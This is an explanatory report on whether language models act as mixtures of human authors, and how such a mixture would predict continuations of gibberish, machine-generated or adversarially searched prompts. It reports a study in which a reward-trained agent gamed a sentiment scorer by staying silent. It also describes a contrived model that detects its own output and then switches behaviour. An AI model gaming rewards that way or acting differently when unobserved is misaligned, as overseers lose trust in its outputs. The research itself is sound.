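# Prompts no human would write, and what the picture of a language model as a mixture of human authors says about them

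## Base models and the idea that they imitate a population of authors

A language model is a computer program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given text. Developers make one by adjusting the numbers in a neural network, a large mathematical function, until it is good at predicting what comes next in documents such as web pages, novels, news stories, forum arguments and program code. People wrote most of that material, and each of them had opinions, habits and a reason for writing. This seems to imply, as a few researchers spelled out around 2022, that a network that predicts such text well must in effect work out what sort of person wrote the words so far and continue as that person would.

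In this picture, which this report calls the author mixture, the model is a weighted set of human authors, and the prompt (the text a user supplies) shifts the weights. The opening lines of a complaint to a hotel raise the weight of irritated guests and lower that of chemists and sports reporters, so the model continues in an irritated tone. The picture works well as a rule of thumb for prompts that somebody might have written. Its implications are much less obvious for a prompt that nobody would write, such as a string of stray symbols and word fragments, a line from a machine's log, or one word repeated a thousand times.

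### Tokens, base models and post-trained models

A model works on tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

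The same numbers also give a probability for a whole text. In the standard notation, which *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) sets out compactly, a text **y** of *T* tokens has the probability

$$p(\mathbf{y}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t})$$

where *θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers and **y**<sub>&lt;t</sub> for everything before position *t*. In words: multiply the probability of each token given the ones before it.

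A base model is a network with this training and no other. A base model asked for the capital of Mongolia may answer, or it may add four more geography questions, because a document that contains one quiz question often contains others. Chat products use post-trained models, which developers make by training a base model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, strengthening the kinds of reply they want. The idea that a model is a mixture of authors is primarily a claim about base models. Many experiments used post-trained models, whose behaviour also reflects the second round of training, so it matters which kind each researcher tested.

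### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a small demonstration of the idea, using an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions (statements like "cats are mammals"), B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. An article by an A-type author is consistent even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

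Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, without bylines, and trained a small network on them. The network had a 512-dimensional internal state and was an LSTM, an older design than the transformers behind current models. It learned only by predicting the next token, which makes it a small base model.

When he sampled new articles from it, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. To see why that is informative, suppose that the two belief sets are equally large and have nothing in common. A network that had merely learned which propositions occur in the encyclopedia would then draw each line from either set with equal chance, and ten A-lines in a row would turn up once in 1,024 articles. Almost everything it wrote would look O-type. The near-even split means that the network mostly stuck to one author for the length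 of an article. (The small surplus of O-type articles may be chance, or it may be slips, since one stray line is enough to turn an A-type article into an O-type one.)

The network's internal state also encoded the author's type. A linear classifier, one of the simplest readouts, identified the type correctly from the state at the fifth token for 98% of new articles, which is probably the best possible accuracy. Under the same assumption about the belief sets, and if each token is one proposition, five propositions drawn from both sets can only come from an O-type author. Five from a single set point strongly to an A-type or B-type author, but an O-type author produces such a run by chance with probability 2 × 1/32, or 1/16. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so even a perfect reasoner would misidentify the type for 1 article in 48, about 2%.

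Last, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles. The network then generated A-type propositions 89% of the time and O-type propositions the rest of the time, so the trace of the author inside it affected its output. The experiment illustrates his thesis that models, while predicting text, sometimes form a representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it, and that this representation then shapes the continuation.

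The encyclopedia example doesn't cover authorless prompts, though. An O-type author will assert anything in either set, so every jumble of known propositions has a plausible author, and the network never had to continue an article that no contributor could have begun.

Real text is messier, and Andreas's evidence from it is patchier. His clearest case is a 2017 LSTM, also a base model, which Alec Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and its value predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by holding that neuron at its highest or lowest value.

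Another case uses questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a generic prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to be truthful raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained any facts about the questions. Andreas does not separate base from post-trained models here, so the result is weaker evidence about base models.

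Andreas also opens with an error from a post-trained version of GPT-3, which wrote that a narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, and then that her mother used to make it for her as a child. The passage is grammatical, but no author with coherent beliefs would write it. Andreas interprets such errors as failures to infer an author or to stay with one. They also show that a model can produce authorless text from an ordinary prompt.

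### Agents, processes and characters

People who hold some version of this picture disagree about what the model imitates and how much of its behaviour the imitation accounts for.

Andreas makes the most modest claim, that models "sometimes" form these representations and that the representations are approximate and partial. His examples cover narrow aspects of belief and intention, all in English. He acknowledges in a footnote that real training data also contain text that people wrote with no particular aim and text from automated processes that have no intentions. He says little about how a model should treat that material.

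The pseudonymous writer janus, also in 2022, went much further. On this account, training on prediction pushes a model towards the general rules by which text unfolds, roughly as a physicist works towards the laws of motion from many observed trajectories. Janus calls the trained network the simulator and whatever unfolds when it runs a simulacrum. A simulacrum can be a person with goals, two people arguing, or a thing with no goals. Predicting the year in a timestamp, for example, depends mostly on knowledge of the world and very little on anyone's intentions. A useful term here is "text process", meaning anything that produces text, whether a person, a program, a sensor, a template or another model.

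janus also raised an objection to the crowd-of-authors image itself. It suggests that the prompt picks out one member of a fixed population. But most prompts that yield coherent text never occurred in the training data, even as fragments, because language lets people combine familiar pieces in endlessly new ways. A model that copes with those prompts has learned something about how the pieces combine, and a roster of past authors does not capture that.

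Because the account is so broad, it rules out less. If the thing simulated can be any process, then for almost any output someone can name a process that would have produced it. janus was describing the ideal that prediction training tends towards, and left open how an actual model would behave under conditions far outside its training data. The central difficulty with prompts that have no author is that many different rules can fit the same training text equally well but give different predictions on text unlike it.

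Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a third version in February 2026. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) claim no originality for the idea and credit Andreas and janus, among others. In this version, a model learns to simulate personas, including real people, fictional characters, and both real and invented AI systems. The friendly assistant in a chat product is one of these personas, which post-training has selected and refined. The researchers gave a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda wants a reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. In the model's continuation, David wrote a lukewarm reference. To produce this, the model needs some representation of what both characters want and of the implied author telling the story. The plain author mixture tends to blur that authorial layer.

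According to the more formal version of the persona selection model, pre-training gives a network a distribution over personas, and post-training updates this distribution as evidence would. When developers reward a reply, they give more weight to versions of the assistant that would have given it and less to the others. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. The researchers do not claim that the assistant character explains everything a chat product does, or that the model always stays in character or plays the part well.

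Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter view that is very close to the author mixture. In this view, a base model keeps a range of hypotheses about the context of its input, including what sort of author wrote it, and further training only reweights them. They consider this somewhat too strong for the evidence. They object to the claim about further training, not the claim about base models, though they don't test the claim about base models separately.

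Later work in 2026 defined "persona" more precisely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it by the source of the data, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, and the persona is whatever stays constant in how they respond to each setting. The paper rightly presents it as a hypothesis that models learn to simulate personas in this sense. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word for stable, recognisable profiles and allows that a model might behave in a consistent way that no psychological description fits. If such behaviour exists, prompts that no person would write are a sensible place to look for it.

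Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. A hash function, for example, scrambles a message into a short code that nobody can feasibly unscramble. A person can easily write a document that gives the code first and the message second, by starting with the message and computing the code from it. To predict the message from the code, a model would have to break the hash. The results section of a scientific paper is a milder case, since the text depends on how the experiment turned out. These examples do not refute the picture of a language model as a mixture of authors, but they do show that even a perfect model of an author's personality can leave out most of what is needed to predict the text.

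### Improbable text and authorless text

A prompt has no plausible author if its probability under every human author in the mixture is negligible compared with that of ordinary text of the same length. The comparison is essential because a text's probability alone is very weak evidence of whether anyone would write it.

If a model gives each actual next token in a 1,000-token page of a novel a probability of one in ten, the whole page has a probability of 10<sup>−1000</sup>. Every other page of the novel is also extremely improbable, because there are so many pages one could write. Shuffling the words makes each one much harder to predict from its neighbours. If the typical probability drops to one in a thousand, the page's probability falls to 10<sup>−3000</sup>. Both probabilities are tiny, so we can tell that the shuffled page is odd only by comparing them.

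One word repeated a thousand times behaves in the opposite way. The first few repeats are surprising, but after a couple of dozen the next is close to certain. Suppose the first twenty tokens together have a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> and each of the other 980 has a probability of 0.999. The whole string then has a probability of about 4 × 10<sup>−31</sup>, vastly higher than that of the page from the novel, even though hardly anyone would write it.

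Such a string may even pass the test for having a human author. If one person in a trillion fills a document that way, out of boredom or with the paste key, the string is still far more probable than any particular page of prose. But a program stuck in a loop explains the string at least as well. The string could also be probable without the model attributing it to any source, because the model may have picked up a learned routine, a general operation such as copying, that runs wherever the text came from. A high probability cannot distinguish between these explanations. Bayes' rule sets the weights in the author mixture by comparing how well human authors explain the prompt with how well the other possible sources do.

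### Four kinds of prompt that nobody would write

Training data contains a lot of machine-generated text, such as server logs, tables of sensor readings and the hidden settings of data files. These have regular forms, which a model can learn as thoroughly as it learns sonnets. Although no person wrote the lines of a log, its source is familiar and the next line is a sensible continuation. Marks and colleagues report one case in which a post-trained Claude model, given a request for a poem without the usual chat formatting, continued it as part of a file of program code. People often appear alongside machine-generated text, for example when they paste error logs into help forums and ask what went wrong.

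Other prompts combine familiar parts in a way that nobody does. An example is a tax form that turns into a love letter halfway down, switches to Portuguese and uses chess moves for its footnotes. Thousands of people could plausibly have written any one of these parts, but nobody would write the whole document, except perhaps a few parodists. Such prompts differ from ordinary writing in degree, because most sentences are new combinations of old parts.

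Search algorithms also produce prompts that no human would write. A researcher picks an output that the model should produce, and the algorithm changes the prompt token by token, keeping changes that make that output more likely. The result is often a mess of word fragments and punctuation. The researcher chose the goal, but the algorithm chose the tokens for their effect on the network, and they communicate nothing to a reader. Marks and colleagues think that such strings exploit faults in the network and are not evidence about which character it should play.

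The last kind of prompt is unusual in its tokens rather than its wording. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one fixed way, called its canonical tokenization. If "table" is a single entry in the vocabulary, the tokenizer uses that entry rather than the five tokens t, a, b, l, e, but a researcher can feed those five to the model directly. Vocabularies may also contain glitch tokens, which the model cannot handle normally, often because they hardly ever appeared in the training text. Authors choose words, and the tokenizer splits them afterwards. The author mixture, taken literally, therefore gives no reason to expect a model to continue "table" differently in its two tokenizations. If the continuations do differ, the cause must be something other than a guess about who was writing.

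## What the author mixture predicts when no author fits

Bayes' rule turns the author mixture into a formula. Suppose that each author *i* has a prior weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, roughly that author's share of the training text. The likelihood *p*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the probability that author *i* would produce the prompt *x*, and *p*<sub>i</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the same author, having written *x*, would put the token *y* next. A model that works as an author mixture then gives *y* the probability

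$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, p_i(x) \, p_i(y \mid x)}{\sum_i w_i \, p_i(x)}$$

The mixture's prediction is a weighted average of what the authors would write next. Each author's weight after the prompt, called the posterior, is the author's prior times their likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all authors so that the weights add up to one.

When somebody could have written the prompt, a language model can infer a likely author. In *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of a news story from New York that opens with the politician John McCain bartending at a seedy nightclub. Many journalists write stories from New York, but hardly any would write this one, though the satirical newspaper *The Onion* might. From some quick samples, Greenblatt judged that code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, assigned about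 90% probability to *The Onion* being the source. The model presumably couldn't identify the particular writer or the year. Greenblatt argues that even for a very capable model, a prompt leaves a distribution of processes that might have produced the text.

### Ten tokens of gibberish

If every author's likelihood is exactly zero, the formula divides zero by zero and has no answer. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) sets 0/0 to 0 by convention, which gives every author a weight of zero, so none contributes to predicting the next token. A neural network always outputs probabilities, so the author mixture wouldn't describe what it does on such a prompt.

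A real person might type anything, if only by accident, so a tiny likelihood is more realistic than zero. The problem is that the mixture's predictions then depend almost entirely on these tiny likelihoods.

Suppose a mixture has two authors with equal priors, and the prompt is ten gibberish tokens. The first author gives each token a probability of 10<sup>−7</sup>, and the second gives each 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. The likelihoods of the whole string are then 10<sup>−70</sup> and 2<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>−70</sup>, or about 10<sup>−67</sup>. The second author therefore has a posterior probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%, even though both authors are extremely unlikely to write the string.

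That confidence depends on probabilities that nobody could measure. If the first author's probability were 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per token instead, the odds would reverse, and the first author would get the 99.9%. A million tokens of this person's writing, the length of several novels, would contain any given gibberish token 0.1 times on average at the original probability and 0.4 times at the new one, so most likely it would not contain the token in either case. Small errors like this hardly matter for an ordinary prompt, because the common words provide most of the evidence, but a gibberish prompt has no common words.

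We can add a third source, a program that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and give it a prior of only one in a million. It produces each gibberish token with a probability of 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is 100 times the better author's probability. After three tokens, the program is already nearly twice as probable as both authors combined. After ten, it is about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> times as probable. For the authors to remain more probable after ten tokens, the program's prior would have to be below about 5 × 10<sup>−21</sup>, and each further token of gibberish lowers that limit by a factor of 100.

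With only the two authors in the mixture, the formula predicts that the model will continue as the second author would. If the noise source is added, the formula instead predicts that all 50,000 tokens are about equally likely to come next. The difference comes entirely from which non-human sources we include, and the idea of a mixture doesn't specify which ones to include.

The example simplifies people by treating an author as drawing each token independently, with the same small chance of gibberish every time. A real person who has typed nine gibberish tokens is quite likely to type a tenth, because something like a cat on the keyboard, a failed paste or a test of a web form is producing them. Suppose that the second author pastes in a block of random tokens once in every million documents. Then her likelihood for the string is at least a millionth of the noise program's, and a defender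 of the author mixture can say that a human author fits. But the continuation would still be noise. Calling its source human doesn't help predict it, because her opinions and prose style don't affect what comes next.

The simplest explanation of a prompt can also be one that nobody expected. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an essay from the early discussion of simulators, illustrates this with a time-travel story. A character arranges things so that, he expects, the only consistent outcome is receiving a note from the future with the right password on it. The note that arrives contains only a warning not to mess with time, which is also consistent and much simpler. A prompt designer who wants a particular author runs the same risk, because the mixture gives the most weight to the simplest explanation of the prompt.

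### When the true source is missing

The gibberish example is one case of a general problem, which is what happens to the posterior when none of the candidates produced the data. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a limited set of candidates as the data accumulate. Berk called this set the asymptotic carrier. It depends on the candidates, on which of them have any prior weight, and on the true source of the data. If the true source is among the candidates, it is the only member of the set. Otherwise the set may have several members, and Berk gave an example in which the weights on them never converge.

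The survivors are the candidates nearest to the true source in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p*\* is the true source, the divergence of candidate *i* from it is

$$D(p^* \,\|\, p_i) = \sum_x p^*(x) \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_i(x)}$$

A candidate's divergence from the true source is the average, over the outputs the true source produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output is under the true source than under the candidate. After *n* observations, the odds in favor of the candidate with the smaller divergence over another are roughly *e* to the power of *n* times the difference in their divergences. A slight advantage per token therefore becomes near-certainty over a long prompt. The posterior measures only how well a candidate fits compared with the others, so it can reach 99.9% for one candidate even when they all fit terribly.

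*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) shows how odd the result can be, using an example with three symbols and three candidate sources. Each candidate produces one symbol 20% of the time and the other two 40% of the time each, and the rare symbol is different for each candidate. The true source produces all three symbols equally often, so an even blend of the candidates would match it perfectly.

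Under Bayes' rule, the prediction is usually that of a single wrong source rather than the blend, and which source it is keeps changing. Each time a symbol appears, the candidate for which it is rare loses half its weight relative to the other two, so the weight shifts toward the candidate whose rare symbol has appeared least often. In a long run the counts drift apart by dozens or hundreds, and the leading candidate holds nearly all the weight until the counts cross and another takes over.

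Bervoets and colleagues study a more cautious learner, which moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian weights at each step, by fractions that shrink as observations accumulate (1/*n* is one suitable choice). They prove that its predictions converge to the best available blend, which in this example is the truth. This matters for language models because nobody has shown that a trained network updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires. An exact Bayesian would usually pick one author for text that belongs to no single author, while a network with a slightly different rule might average several.

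Berk's theorem is the best formal support for the nearest-author prediction, that the model continues as the person who fits least badly, but strange prompts tend to break its conditions. The theorem covers independent draws from one fixed source, and the tokens of a text depend on one another. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extended the result to dependent data when every hypothesis is wrong. His conditions concern the prior and the data source together, and he found no way to guarantee convergence by restricting the prior alone. So someone who knows everything about the mixture but nothing about where the prompts come from cannot tell whether the posterior will converge.

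Kleijn and van der Vaart assume that the smallest divergence is finite, which requires at least one candidate to give some probability to everything the true source can produce. Bervoets and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every candidate gives every possible observation a positive probability, so that the learner is "never surprised". A token that no author ever uses violates both assumptions. All these results also describe what happens as the data grow without limit, whereas a prompt may be ten tokens long. If a search algorithm built the prompt, each token also depends on the model under attack, so the source is far from steady.

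The more familiar guarantee, for a mixture that includes the true source, doesn't help either. Under it, the predictions converge to the truth with probability one, where the probability is the true source's own. A string that the source would never produce falls in the remaining set of probability zero, where the guarantee doesn't constrain the predictions.

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a story. Charlie takes a text produced by Bob's language model and changes it into something the model would never have written. Alice, who has seen plenty of the model's normal output, has to predict how it will continue the changed text. She can use the normal output to compare candidate models, but several may fit all of it equally well and still predict different continuations of the changed text. Even unlimited normal output wouldn't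 tell her which of these to choose, so her answer depends on her prior. The researchers propose a prior that favours candidates with short descriptions.

Anyone who tries to predict a base model's response to a prompt that has no plausible author is in Alice's position. The training text corresponds to the normal output, and the strange prompt corresponds to Charlie's. The guarantees hold for prompts from the same source as the training text because good average prediction in training carries over to later prediction only for those prompts.

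### Can the mixture be wrong?

If the answer depends so heavily on which sources we include, a sceptic may suspect that the idea is empty. A mixture with no limits on its sources can represent any distribution over texts, so it would fit whatever a model did. For every possible text, we can include a source that produces only that text, with a prior equal to the probability that the model gives the text. The formula then returns exactly the model's own predictions, on gibberish and on everything else.

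This objection succeeds against the unrestricted mixture. It's a serious problem for accounts as broad as janus's, but a less serious one for anyone who uses them only as a vocabulary.

If the members of the mixture are fixed in advance, they limit the probabilities the model can give, because a weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the values averaged. For example, if every author in the mixture would follow the prompt with "the" between 1% and 6% of the time, the model must give "the" a probability in that range, however the prompt has shifted the weights. If the model gave it 40%, that would refute that mixture, whatever prior was chosen.

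The test is hard to run on people because it requires knowing what each author would write after the prompt. Nobody knows what a restaurant critic would write after ten tokens of gibberish, since no restaurant critic has been in that position. Researchers who train small models on sources they made themselves do know the right answer, so their experiments are important evidence here.

A middle course is to admit every source that a computer could run and give simpler ones more prior weight, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. In the usual version, a source whose shortest program is *k* bits long gets a weight proportional to 2<sup>−k</sup>. As Mészáros and colleagues point out, every prompt then has some probability, so the division by zero never arises. The prior still constrains the predictions, because if two sources fit the prompt equally well, the one with the shorter program gets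 more weight. But nobody can compute the full mixture, and program lengths depend somewhat on the choice of programming language, so the mixture can't give exact predictions about GPT-style models. It does predict, qualitatively, that behaviour on strange prompts should lean towards simple rules.

So the author mixture makes sharp predictions only when it includes few kinds of author. The narrowest version includes only human authors, and it is the least believable for a model trained on millions of lines of machine output.

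### What training leaves open

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the network computes something like the formula. Training supports that assumption less for authorless prompts than one might think.

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it, and training adjusts the network to lower the average. Let *A* be a set of prompts that together make up a fraction ε of the training distribution. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

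$$L = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{other}} + \varepsilon\,L_A$$

Changing the network's behaviour on *A* changes only the second part. The expected loss moves by at most ε times the larger of the old and new losses on those prompts. Suppose ε is 10<sup>−12</sup> and the network now guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens on *A*, for a loss of about 10.8 per token. The average loss over all text then rises by at most 1.1 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. If ε is 10<sup>−15</sup> and the training text has ten trillion tokens, the prompts in *A* probably never occur in it, in which case the measured training loss doesn't change.

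The loss argument doesn't rule out that a model infers authors even for gibberish. Most ordinary prompts are new too, as janus pointed out, and base models continue them well, because a network doesn't store a separate answer for each prompt. It uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns from common prompts affects its behaviour on rare ones. If it has learned a general method for inferring authors, it may well apply that method to gibberish too. The reason would have to be how the network generalises, because its predictions on gibberish barely affect the loss.

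Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prove that the training loss can also fail to settle whether a model has abilities people care about. They start from a literal mixture of sources, each a hidden Markov model, which is a simple process that emits symbols while moving between unobserved states. Earlier work had proved that a predictor trained on such a mixture can pick up a task from a list of worked examples in its prompt. Reizinger and colleagues show that, for any tolerance, once the list is long enough there is a second predictor that matches the first to within that tolerance on average but gets the task wrong. Long lists of examples are so improbable as documents that wrong answers there barely affect the average. Real language models do learn from such lists, so something besides the loss must be responsible.

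They also trained small Transformers on strings of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s, then gave them prompts with the letters out of order. The networks still made the counts of the two letters equal 43.7% of the time. Two variants with an extra training signal had the same test loss but did this at very different rates.

Greenblatt reaches the same conclusion with an example that needs almost no mathematics. In the example, a trained language model has one token added to its vocabulary that occurs nowhere in the training text. This token has a probability of 1% at every position, and the other tokens' probabilities are scaled down to make room. Once the token has appeared, the model produces only that token from then on.

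The altered model predicts real text almost as well as the original. It gives each real token 99% of its former probability, which adds about 0.01 to the loss. But when it generates text, the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without the new one is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, so 99.996% of generations of that length contain it, and no author in the training data could have produced any of those. Anything can follow the new token without changing the loss on real text. A designer could have the model switch to limericks or insults instead of repeating itself.

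In his other example, every document opens with 30 tokens that are a hash (a scrambled code) of the 30 random tokens after them. Checking that the two halves match is easy, but writing a matching pair one token at a time may be practically impossible. A model could therefore detect after 60 tokens that it is reading its own output, and behave in any way from then on, without raising its loss on genuine documents even by 0.01.

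These models are contrived, and Greenblatt does not claim that ordinary training would produce them. One possible reason it wouldn't is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, tends to find solutions that treat similar inputs similarly, so it would not learn a special rule for one unused token. That explanation depends on the optimiser and the network's design, which is where Greenblatt thinks the answer must come from. He doubts that reasoning from first principles will get much further, and expects more from a rough working model built up from experiments.

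Some evidence suggests that the network's design matters. When Mészáros and colleagues repeated the *a*-and-*b* test with several kinds of network, Transformers evened up the letters on 66% of the impossible prompts and LSTMs on 38%, although both were perfect on ordinary prompts. An author mixture does not predict this difference, because both networks were trained on the same author's text.

### Bayesian imitators in unprecedented situations

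Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an ideal Bayesian, not just an imperfect network, would have a version of this problem. They study the safety of AI agents trained to earn rewards while staying close to a model that imitates people. In their theory, that model predicts by the formula above, with Solomonoff's mixture of all computable sources.

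The central step is to construct a twin for any source in the mixture. Given any event that has not happened yet, such as the first prompt without a recognisable word, the twin behaves exactly like the original until the event and then follows a simple rule, such as outputting nothing or repeating one token. The twin's program is the original program plus a description of the event and the rule. If that description adds Δ bits, the twin's prior weight is at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the original's.

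Training data cannot shrink this ratio, because the two sources have made identical predictions about everything so far, and each observation multiplies both weights by the same number. When the event happens, the twin still has its original share. That share would be about one in a million if the extra description took just 20 bits, though a real description would probably take more. A careful imitator must therefore assign some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take, because its training data never showed them in that situation.

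More data helps very slowly. Simple events stop being novel once they occur, so the simplest event yet to occur takes longer to describe, and Δ grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare a person's second month of life with their most recent month. Both contain something unprecedented, and the recent month's novelty is only a bit harder to describe.

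This gives a better justification for the noise source in the gibberish example. Its prior of one in a million looked arbitrary, but a mixture open to all computable sources always includes some source of that general kind, and no amount of human writing will remove it. The theorem shows only that simple inhuman behaviour keeps a certain low minimum probability after an unprecedented event, not that the behaviour is likely. Cohen and colleagues say that such behaviour would rarely appear in ordinary sampling, but they worry that an agent seeking reward will look for it.

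They tested this on the Mixtral-8x7B base model. The base model played a student in a written conversation, and an agent fine-tuned with rewards played the teacher. The agent received a higher reward when another program scored the student's replies as more positive. A budget limited the agent's total departure from the base model over each 256-token conversation.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms), the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply is scored as neutral, which is a safe half-mark. With a budget of 10, the agent stayed silent part of the time. That budget roughly allows behaviour that the base model would show in one conversation out of 22,000. The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother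 you" with silence. If they are right, the base model gives this simple pattern more probability than the human data justify.

The agent also used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model continued the pattern almost unaided. With the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20. A Bayesian would say that the early silences had shifted the mixture weights to a source that stays silent. But a network that had only learned to continue whatever pattern it finds would do the same, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

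The experiment has other limits as a test of the theory. Mixtral isn't a Solomonoff predictor, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't directly validate the theorem. A silent teacher is also a fairly mild anomaly compared with a page of random tokens. The experiment is best read as evidence that a real base model can be slow to rule out simple continuations that aren't humanlike.

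Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that avoids the problem. It gives each possible next step the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates assigns to it. Where the candidates disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. A language model can't hold back probability in this way, because its next-token probabilities must add up to one even when every source fits badly.

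### Four predictions and how to tell them apart

The arguments above suggest four possible accounts of how a model continues a prompt that no author fits, and which one is right is an empirical question. The nearest-author prediction follows if the mixture contains only human authors, and the text-process prediction follows if it also includes programs, sensors and noise. The other two don't need a mixture. In one, the model's output drifts towards the overall frequencies of tokens as the prompt gets less familiar. In the other, learned routines such as copying and word association produce the continuation.

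The four come apart clearly on a prompt of 500 tokens that a program has picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Prediction | What the model should expect next |
|---|---|
| Nearest author | The writing of whichever person fits least badly, perhaps someone who fills comment boxes with junk |
| Text process | More noise, with every token about equally likely |
| Fallback to the average | Common tokens, such as commas and "the", at about their usual rates |
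| Learned routine | Whatever follows from the fragments, such as a repeat of what came after the last token's earlier appearance |

Testing the nearest-author prediction requires comparing separate continuations of the same gibberish prompt. If the prompt has put 99.9% of the weight on one author, fifty continuations should agree on spelling, interests and opinions that appear nowhere in the prompt. Swapping a few tokens for ones that favour another author should change all those traits together, which none of the other three accounts predicts. Readable prose alone would not be enough to confirm the prediction. Once the model has generated a few sensible words, they become part of its input and point to an author by themselves, so any sample may turn into somebody's coherent essay.

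The text-process prediction can be tested by how flat the model's probabilities are. After uniform noise, a model that continues as the noise source should give "the" a probability of about one in 50,000, whereas a model that has fallen back to the average should give it a few per cent. Drawing tokens at their usual rates is also a text process, but it fits uniformly random tokens worse than the uniform source does. In a mixture that contained both, Bayes' rule would put almost all the weight on the uniform source after 500 tokens.

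If the model falls back to the average, the details of the prompt should also stop mattering. Random tokens, a scrambled recipe and an invented file format should all lead to nearly the same predictions, and the predictions should become more similar as the prompts get stranger. On the text-process account, the predictions should remain different, because the best explanation of a file format differs from the best explanation of noise.

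Learned routines show up when the model does something that its apparent source would not do. A string of 500 random tokens contains, on average, about 2.5 pairs of identical tokens. If the last token of the prompt happens to match an earlier one, a noise source still gives the token that followed the earlier one a probability of one in 50,000. A copying routine would raise that probability far higher, as it would in a poem or a server log. Once several tokens in a row have repeated in order, a looping program also becomes a serious candidate for the source, so the first repeat gives the cleanest test.

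## Training text that no person wrote

The text-process prediction makes sense only if a model assigns some probability to templates, scanners and random generators before it sees the prompt, and it can learn about them only from its training data. Several research groups have examined that data directly. Because they studied texts rather than models, their figures apply equally to base models and the post-trained models built on them.

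### Templates, notices and settings files

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools to count and search text, and ran them on ten collections totalling about 35 terabytes. They found exact duplicates by computing a short code from each document's text and grouping documents with matching codes. Duplicates made up 66% of the documents in The Pile, 49% in RedPajama and 38% in OSCAR, all used to train language models.

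A duplicate can be human writing. The Pile's compilers deliberately repeated the sources they thought best, so human writing makes up much of the 66% that is duplicated. But the most common duplicates mostly come from software. OSCAR contains about 1.8 million copies of a notice telling visitors to register before they log in, or 0.4% of all its documents. Somebody wrote that notice once, and forum software has displayed it ever since. The most common duplicate in The Pile, with 3,775 copies, is a tiny settings file whose author field contains "xcode", the name of Apple's programming tool.

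Elazar and colleagues also looked at document lengths, which should form a smooth curve if people wrote the documents independently. At spikes in the curve, they found a phone directory with one near-identical page per number, and pages that shuffle the same keywords, probably to attract search engines. Nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile are exactly 8,194 characters long. These are computer-generated mathematics exercises, cut to that length.

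Some strings that don't look like human writing are very common in training text. The most frequent ten-token sequence in The Pile is ten dashes, and a run of ten question marks occurs about 9 million times in C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. So a prompt made of repeated punctuation has many precedents in these datasets.

These counts can't be added up to give the total share of text that no person wrote. The categories overlap, and a single page may combine a paragraph a person wrote with a menu a program generated.

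### Scanned, translated and rewritten text

Often a person and a machine both contribute to the wording. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4 and found that the website supplying the most tokens was Google's patent archive. The archive machine-translates foreign patents into English, and over a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English. Older patents had also gone through optical character recognition, software that turns a scanned page into text and makes characteristic mistakes, such as misspelled or missing words. Some patents went through both processes, so the English text in C4 is a machine translation of software's reading of a scanned page that an inventor wrote in German.

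The quantity is small, however. The audit lists about 9,600 patents from offices whose only language is not English, or one in 38,000 C4 documents. This is an upper limit on the number of machine translations among them, because some offices also accept human translations.

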